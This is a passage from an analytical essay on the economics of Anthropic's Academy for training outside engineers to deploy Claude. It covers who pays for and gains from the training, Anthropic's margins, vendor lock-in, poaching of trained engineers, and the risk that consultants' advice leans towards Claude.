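OpenAI has dealt with the conflict partly by letting consultancies invest. Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey put money into the Deployment Company, so they can earn something from projects they lose to it. OpenAI is also spending $150 million on a partner network that includes Bain, Accenture and Boston Consulting Group. The investment helps only the firms in the deal, and a small stake may not make up for losing a large client. The three investors also have engineers learning to deploy Claude in the Academy's first cohorts, so these firms are building skills in Claude while owning part of a company that deploys its main competitor.

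### Whether the Academy is the first of its kind

Anthropic (2026) called the Academy "the first of its kind from an AI company" in its launch announcement. Corfield made a narrower claim to Millward, describing the residency as "first of a kind".

The claim is wrong if the "kind" is teaching outside engineers to deploy a company's AI. Anthropic's Basecamp is older than the Academy. Microsoft launched its Frontier Transformation Engineer badge a month before the Academy, and Accenture and Google Cloud had already announced their 1,000 Gemini engineers, whom Google will certify. Google also opened an Advanced Solutions Lab in the late 2010s, where its specialists taught customers' engineers, though they taught them to build machine learning models rather than deploy agents.

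The claim is stronger if it refers to the residency's combination of a graded simulation, a real project and a badge. Microsoft's badge doesn't require a real project. Google's plan with Accenture comes closer, because those engineers will work on real deployments, but IT之家 describes it as a way to staff clients' projects rather than a course. OpenAI's largest investment is in engineers its own Deployment Company employs. Some of its $150 million for partners may well pay for training, so it could have a similar program that has attracted less attention.

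Palantir worked with Airbus's own engineers years before the Academy, which is an awkward precedent for Anthropic. Anthropic could answer that Palantir isn't an AI company in the same sense, since it is known for data software and not for making its own large language models. That distinction is fair, but it is more about who does the training than about the training itself.

So the claim to be the first of its kind probably holds for little more than this particular combination from a company that makes a leading AI model. Being first is a mild disadvantage for an employer deciding whether to nominate someone, because there are no earlier graduates whose managers the employer could call.

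## Who gains when an AI company pays for training in its own product

Anthropic is paying to train people who work for other companies. Economists have long studied a simpler case, in which an employer decides whether to train its own staff. In the early 1960s the economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many employers, from specific training, which does so at only one. Learning how an insurer's old claims system stores its records is specific training, while learning to test an AI agent on past cases is general, because a bank would value that skill too.

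Suppose general training raises an engineer's worth from $200,000 to $230,000 a year. In Becker's account, rivals bid the engineer's pay up to $230,000. The employer that paid for the training must match that or lose the engineer, so it gains nothing from the training. Becker concluded that workers would have to pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting lower wages while they learn.

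Yet many employers pay for it. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke offered an explanation in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998). An employer knows how good its engineers are, while rivals have to guess. Rivals may suspect that the old employer didn't try to keep an engineer who is looking for a new job, so they offer less than the engineer is worth. If the best outside offer is $212,000, the employer can match it and still gain $18,000 a year from the training.

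Acemoglu and Pischke tested this on German apprentices. Those who left for military service hadn't chosen to go, so later employers had no reason to take their leaving as a bad sign, and they later earned somewhat more than those who stayed. The theory also predicts less training where people often change jobs, as software engineers in San Francisco tend to, because leaving is then no longer a bad sign and outside offers rise.

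Learning to deploy Claude is general training in Becker's sense, since many employers use Claude. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted 11,900 companies that each bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year. But the Academy adds a third party, Anthropic, which sells the product. If a resident leaves Morgan Stanley for another bank that uses Claude, Morgan Stanley loses its investment, but Anthropic loses nothing. Anthropic may even gain if the second bank had hardly used Claude before. It can therefore make sense for a seller to pay for training that no single employer would fund.

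Anthropic is fairly open about this motive. Corfield wants the investment to increase adoption of Claude products as well as improve customers' skills, according to *Anthropic is investing $100 million to train AI engineers* (Kelly, 2026). He also told Millward that Anthropic has a "duty of care" to make sure there are plenty of these engineers. The two reasons are compatible, since customers whose projects succeed will probably buy more.

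### What Anthropic gets back

Suppose Anthropic spends $10,000 training an engineer, and the engineer's employer then spends more on Claude. If Anthropic keeps half of that extra spending after the cost of running the model, it recovers the $10,000 once the employer has spent an extra $20,000.

Half is only an assumption, and Anthropic's October filing for its share offering gives a better estimate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026, with $2.4 billion spent on serving customers. That leaves Anthropic about 85 cents of each dollar. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gave the same margin. At that margin, about $11,800 of extra spending is enough.

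The answer changes a great deal if Anthropic counts other costs too.

| Costs counted | Left from each dollar | Extra spending needed to recover $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 85 cents | $11,800 |
| Serving customers and paying channel partners | 69 cents | $14,600 |
| All computing, including research (second quarter) | 52 cents | $19,300 |
| Nearly all operating costs | 10 cents | $100,000 |

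The first row is the best guide to whether training is profitable, because Anthropic's research costs don't rise when an insurer sorts more claims. The second row matters if the employer buys Claude through a partner. The last row uses the adjusted operating margin that Tully reported, which leaves out share awards to employees and some accounting losses.

The margin can also change quickly. The growth rates in the two Fortune articles imply that only about 12 cents of each dollar was left in the first half of 2025. At that margin, Anthropic would have needed more than $80,000 of extra customer spending to recover $10,000. Competition could lower the margin again by forcing Anthropic to cut prices, a risk the company mentions in its filing.

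The invented insurer would soon spend $11,800. If each of its 1,000 daily claims uses 20,000 tokens, at CRN's August average of $2.34 per million, it would spend about $17,000 a year, and Anthropic would recover its $10,000 in a little over eight months. Recovery would be faster with Claude's best models, which may cost much more than the average. It would be slower if the engineer sent simple claims to a cheaper model, as a good engineer might.

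But the spending counts as a return only if the training caused it. If the insurer would have built the same agent a year later anyway, the residency brings Anthropic one extra year of revenue, which is still enough to cover its cost. If the residency speeds up the project by only three months, Anthropic loses money on that engineer. Anthropic can estimate the training's effect by using its billing records to compare residents' employers with similar customers. It may well find out whether the Academy is profitable before anyone outside the company knows how well it teaches.

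To recover the whole $100 million, Anthropic needs its customers to spend about $118 million more. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, $118 million is less than one day's sales, so the Academy could pay for itself without visibly changing Anthropic's accounts.

### The share offering and Anthropic's other motives

Anthropic has a particular reason to want customers to use Claude more. About 80 percent of its revenue comes from business customers who pay by usage, Kahn reported, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has much less freedom to cut its own spending. Tully put its contracts for computing capacity at $630 billion, about 70 percent of which it can't cancel. If some of that capacity would otherwise sit idle, serving an extra customer costs Anthropic almost nothing,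 and it keeps even more than 85 cents of each extra dollar.

The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic filed for its share offering on 26 October, less than four weeks after it launched the Academy. IT之家 linked the two, describing the Academy as a way to make more companies familiar with Claude and increase its use. The first residents hadn't finished their projects when the shares began trading in November, so the Academy can't have added much revenue by then. It could still have helped Anthropic persuade investors that customers would keep spending.

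If Anthropic funded the Academy partly to impress investors, a very small rise in its valuation would have covered the cost. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) called Anthropic a $1 trillion company, about half the value reported at its listing. Even at that lower figure, a 0.01% rise would equal the Academy's entire $100 million budget. Nobody could detect such a small effect in the share price, so this motive is plausible but almost impossible to confirm.

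Anthropic would probably add that its commercial success serves a wider purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argued that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier. On that view, selling more Claude helps pay for the mission. Whether profit or the mission is the stronger motive makes little difference to an employer deciding whether to nominate someone, because Anthropic gains from more use of Claude either way.

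### Moving an agent from Claude to a rival's model

How much the employer and the engineer gain depends partly on whether the skill is useful without Claude. A good test is to imagine that the insurer's engineer has to move the working claims agent to a competitor's model.

| Part of the work | What still applies | What the engineer must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the use | Sorting claims and leaving payments to people | Nothing |
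| Data | The matched customer and policy records | Checks on how the model reads photographs and long files |
| Instructions | The rules for which team gets which claim | The wording and the amount of detail |
| Software tools | The limits on what the agent may change | Some of the code that connects the tools to the model |
| Tests | The 2,000 past claims and their correct teams | The test run and the analysis of errors |
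| Security review | Answers about the insurer's own systems | Answers about how the new supplier handles data |
| Staff training | When to overrule the agent | Examples of the new model's typical mistakes |

Suppose the new model sorts 88 percent of the past claims correctly on its first run, compared with 93 percent for Claude. The engineer spends three days rewriting the instructions and raises it to 93 percent. The engineer still has to check which claims it gets wrong, because two models with the same accuracy can make different errors. Claude had trouble with injury claims, while the new model might send claims for burst pipes to the fraud specialists. An engineer who learned in the residency to sort errors by type would look for this, but one who had memorised Claude's weaknesses would check the injury claims, find no problem there and miss the errors with burst pipes.

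As a rough guess, moving one modest agent might take four to six weeks instead of twelve, and much of that time would go to waiting for the security team and running a short trial. Moving a whole software department could be far harder. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gives Claude Code 54 percent of the market for AI coding in large companies, and argues that companies have built it so deeply into the systems that test and release their software that they won't switch to a better model from a competitor.

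Shared standards make moving easier. In December 2025, Anthropic published one called Agent Skills for packaging the instructions an agent needs for a particular task. Anthropic reports that more than 70 agent platforms now support it, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. If the insurer's engineer had written the sorting rules as a skill, a competitor's agent could load the same files, though it might not follow them equally well.

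Most of what the residency teaches seems to be useful with any supplier's model. Engineers who used Gemini would also have to build on company data and get through a security review. Corfield's description makes the training sound slightly more specific to Claude. He told Millward that Anthropic wants to "Claude-ify those other bits", meaning the skills that nominees don't already have.

Nobody seems to have measured how well the skill carries over to other models. An employer could test this by giving several Frontier Deployed Engineers a working Claude agent and a week to move it to another model. It could then compare their results with those of equally experienced engineers who did the same task but hadn't taken the residency. Anthropic has little reason to pay for this experiment, but Accenture has good reason to, because it sells projects on both Claude and Gemini.

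### Whether the employer becomes dependent on Anthropic

One objection to the Academy is that an employer with Claude-trained engineers will build everything on Claude and then find it hard to leave. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes argued that Anthropic has to become so deeply integrated into its customers' work that switching would be almost impossible. Engineers who can put agents into many departments are an obvious way to do that.

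Dependence would matter most if prices rose. Forrester argues in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that AI companies still partly subsidise their customers' use, and expects this to change at Anthropic once it answers to public shareholders.

But so far customers don't look trapped. At the end of June they had committed to about $10.8 billion of future spending, Kahn reported, which is less than Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. In Axios's *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the American company Mill, called the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential". The article also cites Ramp figures showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, which would have been unlikely if companies never added or changed suppliers.

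The Academy's first employers also tend to have more than one supplier. At least seven of the eight that Anthropic named have a deal with one of its competitors, use a competitor's model or have invested in a competitor's services company. Eight large firms are a poor guide to other companies, and a manufacturer with 80 employees may well use only one model. A survey of how many companies run the same kind of work on two suppliers' models would be better evidence, because a company with a ChatGPT licence can't necessarily move its claims agent to OpenAI's models.

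Judging by the insurer's numbers, dependence would probably let Anthropic impose a small price rise without losing the customer, but not a large and lasting one. Moving the claims agent to a competitor would cost about $23,000, which is six weeks' pay for an engineer on $200,000 a year. If Anthropic doubled the price of running the agent from $17,000 to $34,000 a year and a competitor charged the old price, the insurer would recover the cost of moving in about 16 months.

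A well-trained engineer can make it easier to leave Anthropic by preparing the test claims and written instructions that a careless builder neglects. These are the slowest parts of a move, and without them the insurer would have to work out what its agent does before it could replace it. An employer worried about dependence could have its engineers run the tests on a competitor's model twice a year. Long contracts may be the bigger danger, because Anthropic has been offering lower prices to customers who promise a minimum level of spending for several years. Those customers have to pay even if their engineers could move every agent in a month.

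### Whether rivals hire the engineers away

In Acemoglu and Pischke's theory, an employer can profit from general training when rivals can't see how good its engineers are. The badge is meant to make that visible, which should worry employers. In the earlier example, the training made the engineer worth $30,000 more and the employer kept $18,000 of it. With a trusted badge, rivals might offer the engineer $225,000, leaving the employer only $5,000 a year.

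Anthropic's money makes up for much of this. If the employer had to pay $10,000 for teaching as well as about $3,000 in salary for the four days, it would need more than two and a half years to recover the cost at $5,000 a year, compared with about seven months if it paid only the salary. The seven-month estimate assumes that places are free, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, and that the employer wanted the 12-week project anyway.

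The employer can also act before a rival makes an offer, most simply by raising the engineer's pay when they earn the badge. It could also ask the engineer to repay the cost of training if they leave within a year, but that would be hard to justify when Anthropic paid for the teaching.

If the Academy reaches its target, an employer that loses a Frontier Deployed Engineer will have thousands of others to try to hire. This helps employers that train people early less, because they may lose an engineer before there are many to choose from. A bank that nominates nobody can wait until 2028 and hire someone another bank sent. If enough employers wait, the Academy will struggle to fill its places, however generous Anthropic is.

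### Whether clients get advice tilted towards Claude

A consultancy's client has the least control over these arrangements. Suppose a retailer asks a consultancy which AI model should answer its customers' emails. The consultant holds Anthropic's badge, the firm needs Claude customers to keep its partner tier, and Anthropic gives the firm money for training and joint marketing. The consultant could recommend Claude in good faith without having tried a cheaper model that would do the job just as well.

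Anthropic has already faced a similar criticism over Claude Corps, which places Claude-trained fellows in charities. The headline of Gamboa's *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (2026) includes the remark "The fox can't guard the henhouse". The objection is stronger for charities, which may have nobody able to question a fellow's advice, than for a large bank, which can judge the advice itself. But a mid-sized retailer that hires a consultancy because it has no AI engineers is in much the same position as a charity.

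One reasonable reply is that a consultant who knows Claude well may build a better system with it than with a slightly superior model they have never used, so recommending Claude can be sound advice. Another is that the large consultancies have similar deals with OpenAI and Google, which give them reasons to recommend several products and make a bias towards Claude in particular less likely. But those deals don't help a client who would be better off with a free open model from a developer that pays consultancies nothing.

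It does even less for a client who doesn't need AI. If the retailer's customers mostly write to ask where their parcels are, a tracking page might remove half the emails. Every resident also arrives with a named Claude project, which makes it awkward for them to conclude that the client shouldn't use Claude.

Clients can protect themselves fairly cheaply. The retailer could ask the consultancy to run 200 old emails through Claude and two other models and report the accuracy and cost of each. A consultant who can't run this comparison probably isn't ready to lead the project, even with a badge. The retailer could also ask what the consultancy receives from each supplier.

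### What the engineer and Anthropic risk

The engineer probably has the best deal of the four parties. The employer pays the engineer's salary, Anthropic apparently pays for most of the teaching, and the engineer keeps the skill after leaving. In the example above, $13,000 a year moved from the employer's gain to the engineer's pay because of the badge. The main risk is that the title loses value if Claude falls behind or clients stop trusting the assessment. The skill should last longer than the title, particularly for an engineer who has also deployed something on another company's model. A senior engineer who spends several years on agents may also fall behind in an old specialism, such as payment systems, that would have kept paying well.

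Anthropic's main risk is a version of the problem Becker described. If most of the training works with any model, Google and OpenAI will benefit from engineers Anthropic paid to train, just as rival banks benefit from people Morgan Stanley trained. Anthropic could reduce this risk by teaching only skills specific to Claude, but the course would then be worth less to employers and out of date within months.

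Anthropic can probably afford the loss. If half of what employers spend on a trained engineer's agents went to competitors, Anthropic would recover its $10,000 once that spending reached about $23,600, roughly the cost of running two agents like the insurer's for eight months.
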